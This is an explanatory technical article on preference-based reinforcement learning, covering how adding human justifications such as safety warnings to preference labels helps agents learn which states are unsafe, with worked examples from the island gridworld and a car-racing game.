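# Adding Reasons to Human Preference Labels to Teach an Agent What Is Unsafe

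## Reinforcement learning, human preferences and unsafe states

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a software agent without requiring anyone to write its goal as a formula first. A person compares two actions, or two short clips of behaviour, and says which is better, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to fit many such answers. For example, an agent controlling a small robot on an island might propose two moves, one along the beach and one into the sea. The person rejects the second because it would destroy the robot. If the agent receives only the rejection, the training data are the same as if the second move had been a harmless detour. The agent learns to favour the beach at this spot, but it does not learn that the sea is deadly or that the next stretch of shore calls for care. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) adds this missing information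 to the training data in the form of justifications, the reasons people give for their preferences.

### States, actions and rewards

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment. For the island robot, it is the cell where the robot stands. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. The agent behaves according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r, a number that measures how good the step was. This notation is standard and is used throughout *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026). An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as success, death or a time limit. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to maximise the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

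The unsafe region is the set of states, or of actions taken in them, that the agent must avoid. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) follows common practice in assuming that an agent can recognise an unsafe state because the episode ends there or the environment returns a cost signal. The agent gets either sign only after it has reached the state. A person who knows that water can damage a robot can warn the agent beforehand.

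The island is a standard test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as Island Navigation, one of a set of small worlds made of square cells, each designed to bring out one safety problem. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and walls block it. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The agent loses one point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. A newer version, MASA's *Island Navigation*, has 8 by 6 cells, with the start at coordinates (4, 1) and the goal at (3, 4), and takes off 50 points for entering the water. A route of n moves to the goal therefore scores 50 − n, and the shortest possible route is four moves.

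With those numbers, the reward does not identify the water as off-limits. A robot that wanders on dry land until the 300-step limit scores −300, while one that enters the water on its tenth move scores −59. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) also points out that moving away from the goal on this grid coincides with reaching the water. Someone who cares only about progress will therefore often give the same answer as someone who cares only about safety, so good results on this grid are weak evidence that a method can distinguish the two motives.

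### The safe exploration problem

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is fatal by taking it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that would learn to avoid posts only by hitting one. The safe exploration problem is how to build an agent that respects safety constraints while it learns as well as afterwards.

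In the island environment, Leike and colleagues gave the agent its distance to the nearest water cell as extra information and required that this distance stay above zero, even during learning. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal but entered the water more than 100 times, because neither had any mechanism for using the constraint.

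A hundred drownings is a lot for such a small world. An 8 by 6 grid with four moves has at most 192 combinations of cell and move, and only those next to the water can be fatal. An agent that remembered every death would drown at most once for each fatal combination. The other deaths probably occur because these algorithms explore by making random moves. Rainbow began with only random moves and reduced their share to 1 per cent over 900,000 steps, so it could keep drowning in the same places. The number of deaths also depends on the algorithm and the set-up. Kazantzidis and colleagues (2022) found that an agent using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total reward to expect from each action in each state, died at least 20 times before it found the best route. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) reported about 2,300 deaths with a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability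 of actions that led to high reward.

Mani and colleagues show how a heavier penalty for drowning can go wrong. They trained an agent on four variants of the island, with a negative reward for entering the water and a positive one only at the goal. The early deaths left the agent with low value estimates for every state, including the safe ones. It stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, which avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal. When they added the distance to the water to the agent's description of its state, it learned to rate cells near the water low and cells further inland high, explored more of the island and reached the goal. The agent had already been penalized for entering the water but had lacked information about where the danger lay. A reason from a person might supply such information, although Mani and colleagues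 took theirs directly from the map.

Researchers are still working on safe exploration without a human teacher. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central conflict, which is that cautious exploration reduces violations during training but may keep the agent from discovering a faster or even a safer route. An action can look dangerous simply because the agent knows little about it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this uncertainty by sampling from a set of plausible models of the environment and requiring the policy to be safe in every sampled model. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) confines learning almost entirely to a set of safe states, which somebody has to define in advance. Frye and Feige instead assume that people already understand the dangers of the environment and can pass on what they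 know. This assumption holds for water and posts but not for dangers that nobody has recognised yet, a limit that applies to any method of learning safety from human judgements.

### Learning from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to score either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built on earlier work with rankings and ratings and applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of segments, which are one- to two-second clips of consecutive states and actions. For each pair, they chose one segment, called the two equal or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. The agent never saw the game's true score. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions with the environment, and about an hour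 of a person's time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip.

The answers train a reward model, a learned function r̂(s, a) that scores states and actions so as to reproduce people's judgements. Let R₁ be the sum of r̂ over the first segment and R₂ the sum over the second. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores, gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

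P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

P depends only on the difference between the two sums. When R₁ and R₂ are equal, P is 0.5. When R₁ is larger by 1, P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and when it is larger by 3, P is about 0.95.

Each preference label enters the training data as a number μ, which is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if the second and 0.5 if neither. (A stated reason can turn μ into a graded label, with further values in between.) Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

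L = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

When P is 0.73, a person who agrees with the model and prefers the first segment adds about 0.31 to the loss, while one who prefers the second adds about 1.31. The second answer therefore causes a much larger change in the model's scores. With μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two segments' scores widens, and the formula is the same whether the losing segment was fatal or a little slow.

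Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction for a gap of 1 then drops from 0.73 to 0.71, and no gap can raise it above 0.95. Without this adjustment, a single mistake on an obvious pair would add a very large loss.

### Training a reward model or training the policy

A reward model does not act. Christiano and colleagues hand its scores to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible while new comparisons keep correcting the model. Frye and Feige leave out the middle step and train the policy on the preferences themselves. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in the same state, their formula for the probability that the person prefers the first is

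P = π(a₁ | s) / (π(a₁ | s) + π(a₂ | s))

and the loss has the same form as before. If the policy gives the beach a probability of 0.4 and the sea 0.1, the predicted preference for the beach is 0.8, and a person who confirms it moves the policy further that way. The formula is Bradley–Terry again, with the network's raw score for each action in place of the summed reward.

Frye and Feige had two reasons for this choice, the first of which is safe exploration. An agent with a reward model learned from comparisons must still search for high reward, and if it searches in the real world it will repeatedly try dangerous actions. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave the same reason in 2022 for training the policy directly. Their 2026 method goes back to a reward model, but people compare clips from a learned simulator, where a crash does no damage.

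The second reason is an ambiguity in the reward model. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so no comparison between them can reveal the constant. But whole episodes differ in length, so the constant can change which one has the higher total. Frye and Feige give an example from another of the gridworlds, in which the agent can take a short route that pushes a box irreversibly into a corner or a longer one that does no harm. With +1 for the goal and −1 for the irreversible push, the safe route totals 1 and the harmful one 0. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every step lowers the safe route's total to −6, because it takes seven steps, and the harmful route's to −5, because it takes five. Both reward models fit the human answers equally well, but the second leads the agent to take the harmful route. Christiano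 and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the average reward at zero. Frye and Feige reply that the right average differs from task to task, and that finding it by experiment is a new form of unsafe exploration.

On the island, Frye and Feige ran 1,000 trials with each method. Direct policy learning reduced the average number of deaths before the agent reached an optimal policy from about 2,300 to 47, using 51 comparisons. When the agent also asked about nearly every move in unfamiliar surroundings before making it, the average fell to 0.6 deaths, with 49 questions. These results make the approach look somewhat better than it is. A program stood in for the person, made no mistakes, and calculated its answers from the long-term value of each move, which gave the agent far more information than the policy-gradient learner gets from reward alone. Direct policy learning is also short-sighted,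 because the agent repeats the judgements it has received. Frye and Feige had to add a further stage, with longer and longer clips, before the agent could do better than its teacher.

### Choosing the questions and giving reasons

Collecting human answers takes time and money, so most of these methods use active learning, in which the learner selects the examples that a person will label. The 2026 method of Kazantzidis and colleagues instead draws pairs of clips at random from runs that a person has played in the simulator. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models on different samples of the data and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. Frye and Feige use familiarity. Their agent asks before acting with probability p^f, where f is the number of questions it has already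 asked in the same surroundings. In a new place f is 0, so the agent always asks. After ten questions it still asks about 90 per cent of the time if p is 0.99, and almost never if p is 0.5. Both criteria measure the agent's uncertainty, but neither specifically targets danger. After learning that a move is fatal, an agent has reason to ask next about nearby moves.

To learn that an option is unsafe, the agent needs a justification along with the preference. A safety justification states that at least one of the compared options is unsafe. A default justification is any other reason, such as faster progress towards the goal. In the 2022 experiments, the person could either warn that at least one of the moves would lead to death or state that both were safe. The 2026 method lets people tick several safety justifications, which suits its car-racing game, where the dangers are grass, potholes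 and other cars.

Ticking a reason on a list takes little effort, and each reason's meaning is settled before training starts, so a program can convert it into a number by a fixed rule. But somebody has to write the list, and a person who notices a danger that is not on it has nothing to tick. In free text, that person could explain where the danger is and how it arises, for example that the move is harmless in itself but leads to a spit of land with water on three sides. However, the explanation has to be interpreted before it can affect a reward model or a policy, and the interpretation can be wrong.

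## Why a preference does not reveal why an action is bad

Suppose the island robot stands at the water's edge with three possible moves: towards the goal, away from the goal over dry land, or into the water. A person compares the move towards the goal with each of the other two and prefers it both times. One answer is about speed and the other about survival, but both enter the training data as μ = 1. Here are two reward models that agree with both answers:

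| Move | Correct model | Mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Away from the goal | 0 | −10 |
| Into the water | −10 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct model predicts the preference for the goal over the retreat with probability 0.73, because the gap is 1, and the preference for the goal over the water with probability above 0.9999, because the gap is 11. In the mistaken model, the two probabilities are swapped. The total loss is about 0.31 either way, so training does not favor either model. But if something blocks the way to the goal, the agent takes whichever of the two remaining moves its model rates higher, which is the retreat under the correct model and the water under the mistaken one.

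Training the policy directly on the two answers does not help. It raises the probability of moving towards the goal, but does not determine how the policy should divide the remaining probability between dry land and water.

One more comparison would settle this case. If the person prefers the retreat to the water, the mistaken model's loss rises by about 10, and training will correct the model. But some ambiguities remain no matter how many comparisons the person makes.

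### The missing zero point

Bradley–Terry uses only the differences between rewards, so the rewards (1, 0, −10), (11, 10, 0) and (−1, −2, −12) all make the same predictions. All three sets rank the water last, but none includes a threshold below which a move counts as unsafe. If a designer decides that a negative reward means a move is unsafe, only the water is unsafe under the first set, no move is unsafe under the second, and every move is unsafe under the third.

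The answer "equal" also leaves out the person's reason. On a wide beach, a person may call two moves equal because both are harmless. At the tip of a spit, with water to the left and right, the person may call two moves equal because both are fatal. Both answers become μ = 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two moves have the same score, whatever that score is. Asking about safety does not automatically solve the problem. Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026) ask whether each clip is safe, but they give a pair of unsafe clips the label 0.5, the same label as a pair of equally good safe clips. The training data contain only the clips and the label, so the reward model cannot learn from this answer that both clips were unsafe.

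Whether the missing zero point matters depends on how the rewards are used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Several reward functions may fit the same data, even unlimited data, but the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless for picking the best of three moves. It is also harmless in a task that never ends, because with a discount factor γ, a constant c adds the same amount, c / (1 − γ), to every course of action.

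When episodes can end early, the constant can change which behaviour has the higher total, as it did in Frye and Feige's box-pushing task. Episodes on the island can also end early. Under the correct model, a robot that drowns on its first move there totals −10, and one that wanders over dry land for 20 steps totals 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these totals to −11 and −20, so drowning now has the higher total.

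The zero point matters even more if the agent should stop and call for help when every available move is unsafe. A ranking always has a top entry, so at the tip of the spit, where every move ends in drowning, the agent can only pick the move ranked least bad. A directly trained policy has the same limitation, since its probabilities must add up to 1 even if all the moves are fatal.

Christiano and colleagues fix the average reward at zero, which settles the constant but does not show how low a reward must be to indicate danger. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) note in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips and do not uniquely identify the reward of each step. They therefore add a penalty for large rewards and for abrupt changes from one step to the next. This makes the reward smoother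 but can give low rewards to the wrong steps. If a three-step clip ends in the water and its total should be −9, the penalty favours (−3, −3, −3) over (0, 0, −9), although the first two steps may have been perfectly safe. The penalty also pulls rewards towards zero, so when two clips differ by 10 it favours scores of +5 and −5, even if both clips were fatal.

### How much information an answer carries

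An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits of information, and carries that much only if all the possibilities are equally likely. A strict choice between two clips therefore carries at most one bit, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the limit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The 2022 method of Kazantzidis and colleagues adds a yes/no warning to these three answers, which gives six combinations and a limit of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

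The warning adds at most one bit, and usually less. If one question in ten involves a fatal move, the warning carries about 0.47 bits on average, and if one in a hundred does, about 0.08. A warning is therefore most informative when the agent asks about places where danger is a real possibility. Some of the information can also be lost before it reaches the model. When both kinds of "equal" receive the label 0.5, the six combinations become five labels, and the limit for the preference and warning together falls to 2.32 bits.

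A second comparison can carry up to 1.58 bits and the warning adds at most one, but that does not by itself make the comparison more useful, because the two provide different information. The comparison adds to what the agent knows about the ranking, while the warning shows where in that ranking danger begins.

### Causal confusion

Comparisons can also mislead an agent about which feature of a move made it bad. In causal confusion, an agent learns a feature that merely accompanied the preferred options instead of the one that made them preferred. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the person always sees a large red box and a small blue one and chooses the large one, a reward model can fit every answer by rewarding red. It will then choose a small red box over a large blue one. The researchers later tested this kind of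 confusion in simulation with coloured objects. On the island, an agent would make the same error if it penalised distance from the goal when the person objected to the water.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out the main early study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose tasks with a known true reward, so that a program could answer the comparisons without error. In the three main tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made clips of varying quality by replacing between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They trained a reward model on every pair of clips, tested it on pairs it had not seen, and then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

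| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs (52,326 comparisons) | Success after 780 comparisons | After 7,140 | After 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

The reward models predicted preferences on unseen pairs almost perfectly, yet most of the resulting policies were poor. The learned reward gave the failed policies higher scores than the good ones, so bad policy training does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, for instance, the failed policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

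The feeding task shows how this can happen. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the clips, so a model could use the signed difference in position instead of the distance. The two agree in front of the face, but a reward based on the signed difference keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training clips. In both cases, maximising the learned reward led the robot into situations that the comparisons had hardly covered.

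Testing a reward model on more comparisons of the same sort is therefore a poor way to certify it. The model may score well because the test set contains the same accidental correlation as the training data. An agent that has learned to avoid the direction where the water lies, rather than the water itself, would pass every test on its own island but drown on one where the water lies between it and the goal.

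Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task, where the arm's speed and joint angles had no bearing on the answers. It did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it wrongly. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when the model could observe everything relevant. Telling an agent that water is the problem would presumably help little if the agent cannot sense water.

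### Would more or better comparisons be enough?

More comparisons help in some tasks. In the table above, feeding improves from 6 to 60 per cent as comparisons are added, although reaching and scratching barely change. Tien and colleagues also found that more comparisons helped in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons the reward model was confused, but with 7,140 it gave the good policy about as much reward as the policy trained on it, and with 52,326 it gave the good policy more. So comparisons may be enough when one visible feature decides nearly every answer. Adding comparisons is less promising when people make mistakes. In one test with a simulated person who mislabelled just under 3 per cent of the pairs, more comparisons appeared to make the policy worse.

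Better comparisons can expose a mistaken model, but the agent can choose them only if it already has some doubt about which feature matters. The choice between retreat and water exposed the mistaken model at once, and a clip of a spoon behind somebody's head should do the same for the feeding robot. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) accepts that each comparison carries little information and proposes that the robot choose the comparisons from which it expects to learn most. But if all of an agent's candidate models reward red boxes, they will make the same predictions about colour, and the agent will not expect to learn anything by testing it.

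Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a simpler remedy. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old clips, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. At the end, the reward model still had a low test error and the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because the new runs should have contained the behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. The experiment does not establish why the corrections failed, and a different training schedule might do better.

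Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested the choice of questions more directly. They built six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In one, the agent must carry a glass of water through a gap in a row of lava to reach a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Runs that go straight to the goal and stop there end with calm water, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

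The researchers compared ordinary preference learning with two established methods for choosing which comparisons to ask people to judge. The first method picks the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model the most, and the second picks the one that rules out the most candidate reward functions. On the lava task, the average returns were 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, 13.3 for the first method and 9.8 for the second. With only five runs each and standard deviations between 8 and 13, these differences are weak evidence that either method is better. Across the tasks, the two methods were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary preference learning.

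Chen and colleagues' own method did better, scoring 17.7 on the lava task with a standard deviation of 2. It chooses an informative run and adds it to a complete ranking of the runs seen so far, which gives a preference between that run and every other without asking about each pair. They acknowledge that the statistical evidence for its advantage is modest. A wrong answer may also do more damage when the method derives many preferences from it. Still, the result suggests that well-chosen comparisons can reduce causal confusion, so it is too strong to claim that only reasons can.

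Even if a person ranks all the moves and puts every safe one above every unsafe one, the ranking does not show where the safe moves end. A ranking of n moves leaves n + 1 places where the boundary could lie, from "all of them are safe" to "none of them is", so the small island's 192 combinations of cell and move leave 193. More comparisons between the moves would not narrow these down, but eight correct yes/no answers about safety would find the right one, because each answer can halve the possibilities.

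A ranking also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a shortcut leads to the goal nine times out of ten and into the water otherwise. If the rewards are 1 for the goal, 0 for retreating and −10 for the water, the shortcut's expected reward is −0.1, so the agent should retreat. If the water's reward is −5 instead, the expected reward is 0.4, so the agent should take the shortcut. The ranking is the same in both cases. In theory, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of the gap between two rewards from how often people choose the worse outcome. People would choose water over retreat about once in 22,000 comparisons with the first set of rewards and about once in 150 with the second. But if they also answer at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the rates become 5.0 and 5.6 per cent, and telling them apart would take thousands of answers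 to the same question.

Adding a reference option to each question, such as standing still, isolates safety only if that option is worse than every safe move and better than every unsafe one. A person might prefer standing still to a certain move because the move is unsafe, or only because it wastes time. "End the run now" might work as the reference option if the person always wants a safe run to continue. But a person who answers that question is giving a yes/no judgement about safety in the form of a preference. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) observes that existing methods typically keep to one format of question, but here it is simpler to add a second format that asks for the judgement directly. Some methods go further and learn the safety constraint separately from the reward.

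However, a yes/no warning does not resolve causal confusion. If every fatal move on the island leads both into the water and away from the goal, the agent cannot tell from a warning which of the two makes the move fatal. It can if the person also gives the water as the reason. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter, when people know. Their scratching task gives some idea of how much this could help. Extra data and a larger model did not produce a working policy, but performance rose sharply once the reward model received an input indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

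## Turning a stated reason into a graded preference label

Training data must be numeric, so a program has to convert each justification into a number. In 2022, Kazantzidis and colleagues did this by adding two values to the usual three for the preference label μ. They kept 1 and 0 for preferences with a safety justification and used the milder labels 0.75 and 0.25 for preferences with a default justification.

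The numbers 1 and 0.75 are justification weights. If the first option wins, μ is the weight of the justification given, and if the second wins, μ is 1 minus that weight. The designer chooses a weight for safety, w_s, and one for the default justification, w_def. Both must be above 0.5 and at most 1, and w_s should be the larger.

On the island, the person adds a yes/no warning to each preference. For the car-racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the questions. The person watches two clips and says whether the first is safe and whether the second is safe. The program asks for a preference only if both are. Both versions lead to the same labels:

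| Preference and warning | Clip-by-clip answers | μ | With weights 1 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferred, warning | First safe, second unsafe | w_s | 1 |
| Second preferred, warning | First unsafe, second safe | 1 − w_s | 0 |
| Equal, warning | Both unsafe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First preferred, no warning | Both safe, first preferred | w_def | 0.75 |
| Second preferred, no warning | Both safe, second preferred | 1 − w_def | 0.25 |
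| Equal, no warning | Both safe, equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In one example pair from the paper, the car on the left barely moves and the car on the right safely takes a turn. A plain preference for the right-hand clip gives μ = 0. Under the new rule, the person calls both clips safe and prefers the right-hand one, so μ = 0.25. If the left-hand car had driven onto the grass, μ would be 0 and the person would not need to answer a third question.

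The researchers chose the clip-by-clip questions because people find them more natural for recorded clips. They call the two versions equivalent, but that holds only if people always call two unsafe options equal. Suppose the car touches the kerb in one clip and ends up deep in the grass in the other. In the first format, a person can prefer the kerb clip and add a warning, which gives a label of 1 or 0. In the second format, the same person calls both clips unsafe and the program records 0.5. This difference hardly matters on the island, because all drownings are equally bad.

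### The reward gap behind each label

A graded label changes what the reward model aims for. Write Δ for the gap R₁ − R₂ between the summed rewards of the two clips. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the slope of the predicted probability P is P(1 − P), so the slope of the cross-entropy loss for one pair is

dL/dΔ = −μ(1 − P) + (1 − μ)P = P − μ

The loss falls as the gap widens while P is below μ, and rises once P is above it. It is therefore lowest where P = μ, which gives

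Δ = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

| μ | Gap with the lowest loss | Odds for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 49 to 1 |
| 1 | unbounded | unbounded |

With μ = 0.75, training widens the gap up to 1.10 and narrows any larger gap. For example, if the model predicts a gap of 3 and the person agrees with the model for a default reason, training makes the gap smaller.

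This limit resolves the ambiguity at the island's shoreline. Plain labels could not separate the correct model, which assigns 1 to the goal, 0 to the retreat and −10 to the water, from one that swaps the last two rewards. With graded labels, the total loss is 0.56 for the correct model and 3.06 for the mistaken one. Nearly all of the extra loss arises because the mistaken model puts a gap of 11 between the goal and the retreat, while the gap that fits the label is 1.10. The agent therefore learns to rank the retreat above the water, although nobody compared them.

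A given change in weight affects the gap more when the weight is close to 1. Raising a weight from 0.6 to 0.75 adds about 0.7 to the gap, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. Raising it from 0.99 to 1 removes the limit on the gap altogether, so lowering a weight from 1 to 0.98 has a larger effect than a 0.02 change between lower weights.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, μ = 0.75 can also naturally be read as a 75% chance that the person would choose the first option, but the justification rule gives this label even to someone who would choose the faster car every time. It also gives 0.75 whether the winning car covered slightly more road or ten times as much, so the label reflects the type of reason, not how strongly the person felt.

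As a result, default labels can conflict with each other. Suppose a person compares every pair among three safe clips, one fast, one medium and one slow. Each label sets a target gap of 1.10, but the three targets can't all be met because the gap between fast and slow is the sum of the other two. The best compromise puts neighbouring clips 0.76 apart and the two extremes 1.51 apart. The clips stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are smaller than they would be if the person had compared only neighbouring clips.

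### The same label applied to a policy

With no reward model, the 2022 method replaces P with the first move's share of the two moves' combined probability, so the loss for one comparison is lowest when

π(a₁ | s) / π(a₂ | s) = μ / (1 − μ)

At μ = 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 fit this label exactly, as do 0.03 and 0.01. At μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the rejected move's share approaches zero.

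If the goal is preferred to the retreat with μ = 0.75 and to the water with μ = 1, the policy that fits best gives the goal, the retreat and the water probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With plain labels, training would drive down the retreat's probability along with the water's. Keeping the retreat at 0.25 slows the agent little, because Kazantzidis and colleagues have it take its most probable move whenever it acts without asking. The agent draws the moves it asks about from its policy, so harmless alternatives continue to come up in its questions.

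A default answer can also weaken the policy's preference when it agrees with it. If the policy gives a move along the beach a probability of 0.4 and a harmless detour 0.1, the odds are 4 to 1. If a person then prefers the beach because it is faster, that answer pulls the odds back towards 3 to 1.

### When several reasons apply

A racing clip can show more than one danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues handle this by listing the possible justifications from most to least severe and letting the most severe one that applies decide the label. In their obstacle version of the game, the list is a collision with another car, a pothole, grass and then the default justification. Let Jₖ be 1 if justification k applies and 0 if it does not, with the default last and always equal to 1. Let P now stand for the person's answer. The label is

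μ = Σₖ [ ∏ᵢ₍ᵢ<ₖ₎ 𝟙(Jᵢ = 0) ] · 𝟙(Jₖ = 1) · m(wₖ, P)

where 𝟙(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and m(wₖ, P) is wₖ if the person prefers the first clip, 0.5 if the clips are equal and 1 − wₖ if the person prefers the second. The product is 1 only when no more severe justification applies, so exactly one term of the sum survives.

Suppose the car on the left hits a pothole and another car, while the one on the right stays safely on the road. The person prefers the right-hand clip. For illustration, let the weights be 0.98 for cars, 0.95 for potholes, 0.9 for grass and 0.75 for the default:

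| Justification | Applies? | More severe ones all absent? | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Yes (it heads the list) | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 |
| Pothole | Yes | No | 0 |
| Grass | No | No | 0 |
| Default | Yes | No | 0 |

So μ = 1 − w_car = 0.02, and the reward model should score the right-hand clip 3.89 higher. If the car on the left had hit only the pothole, μ would be 0.05 and the gap 2.94. Many of the experiments use w_car = 1, which makes μ 0 and the gap unbounded.

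Only the most severe reason counts, so the person needs to name only that one, and the default is already selected when the question appears. But the pothole in the example therefore has no effect on the label. The researchers mention that a rule combining several reasons might be interesting. One possible rule would add the gaps, which is the same as multiplying the odds. The left-hand clip would then score 3.89 + 2.94 = 6.83 lower, and a crash with a pothole would rank below a crash alone.

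The rule also doesn't account for danger in the preferred clip. If the car in the left clip crashes into another car and the car in the right clip hits a pothole, a person may well prefer the right clip. The most severe reason is again the crash, so μ is 0.02 and the target gap is 3.89, the same as if the right clip had shown a clean drive. But the weights imply that a crash is 3.89 below a clean drive and a pothole is 2.94 below it, so the gap between these clips should be only 0.95.

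### What Theorem 1 proves

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a 2026 conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, states as Theorem 1 that reward models learned with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The longer 2026 paper repeats the theorem. The proof splits the loss into a sum over pairs with at least one unsafe clip and a sum over pairs of safe clips. It then uses the fact that safety labels lie further from 0.5 than default labels, so they produce larger gradients and influence the model more.

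The slope derived above, P − μ, shows when a safety label has the stronger effect. When the model rates both clips as equally likely to be preferred, P is 0.5. The slope then has size 0.5 for a safety label of 1 and 0.25 for a default label of 0.75, so the safety label changes the scores twice as fast. The two sizes are equal at P = 0.875. At P = 0.95, the safety label's slope has size 0.05 and the default label's has size 0.20, and the default label now narrows the gap between the scores. The conference proof does not mention this limit and concludes that the model will "inherently" put safety first. In the longer paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues add that the gradient is larger "around uncertain predictions", but they do not change the theorem.

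A pair of two unsafe clips is an exception even near P = 0.5. It belongs to the safety group, but its label is 0.5, so its slope there is zero. The total effect on the model also depends on how many pairs of each kind are in the training data. With nine default pairs for every safety pair, all at P = 0.5, the default pairs have a combined slope of 2.25 and the safety pair has a slope of 0.5. The racing data had a much larger share of pairs with an unsafe clip, because the user had been told to drive into unsafe states on purpose. Of the 428 pairs that at least one of two labellers answered, 325 were critical queries, in which at least one clip was unsafe.

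A gradient describes how fast the scores change, and the theorem is about where they end up. A small example with w_s = 0.95 and w_def = 0.75 meets all of its conditions and contradicts its conclusion. Take four safe clips in which the car drives fast, at medium speed, slowly and hardly at all, and a fifth in which it drives fast and ends up on the grass. A person compares each safe clip with the next slower one, and the fast safe clip with the one on the grass:

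| Clip | Score when every label fits exactly |
|---|---|
| Fast, on the road | 0 |
| Medium, on the road | −1.10 |
| Slow, on the road | −2.20 |
| Fast, onto the grass | −2.94 |
| Barely moving, on the road | −3.30 |

This reward model has the lowest possible loss on all four comparisons, yet it ranks driving onto the grass above barely moving. An agent that had to choose between those two would leave the road. One comparison between them would correct the order, and a large random sample of pairs will probably contain some like it. The method is therefore reasonable in practice, but the proof does not use this property of the sample.

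A better argument is available for w_s = 1, where the score gap has a limit in default comparisons but not in safety comparisons. If default comparisons link all the safe clips, directly or through other safe clips, their scores stay within a finite range. Every unsafe clip that has lost to a safe one keeps falling and, with enough training, ends up below all of them. Plain preferences don't guarantee this because every gap can grow without limit, whatever the reason for the preference.

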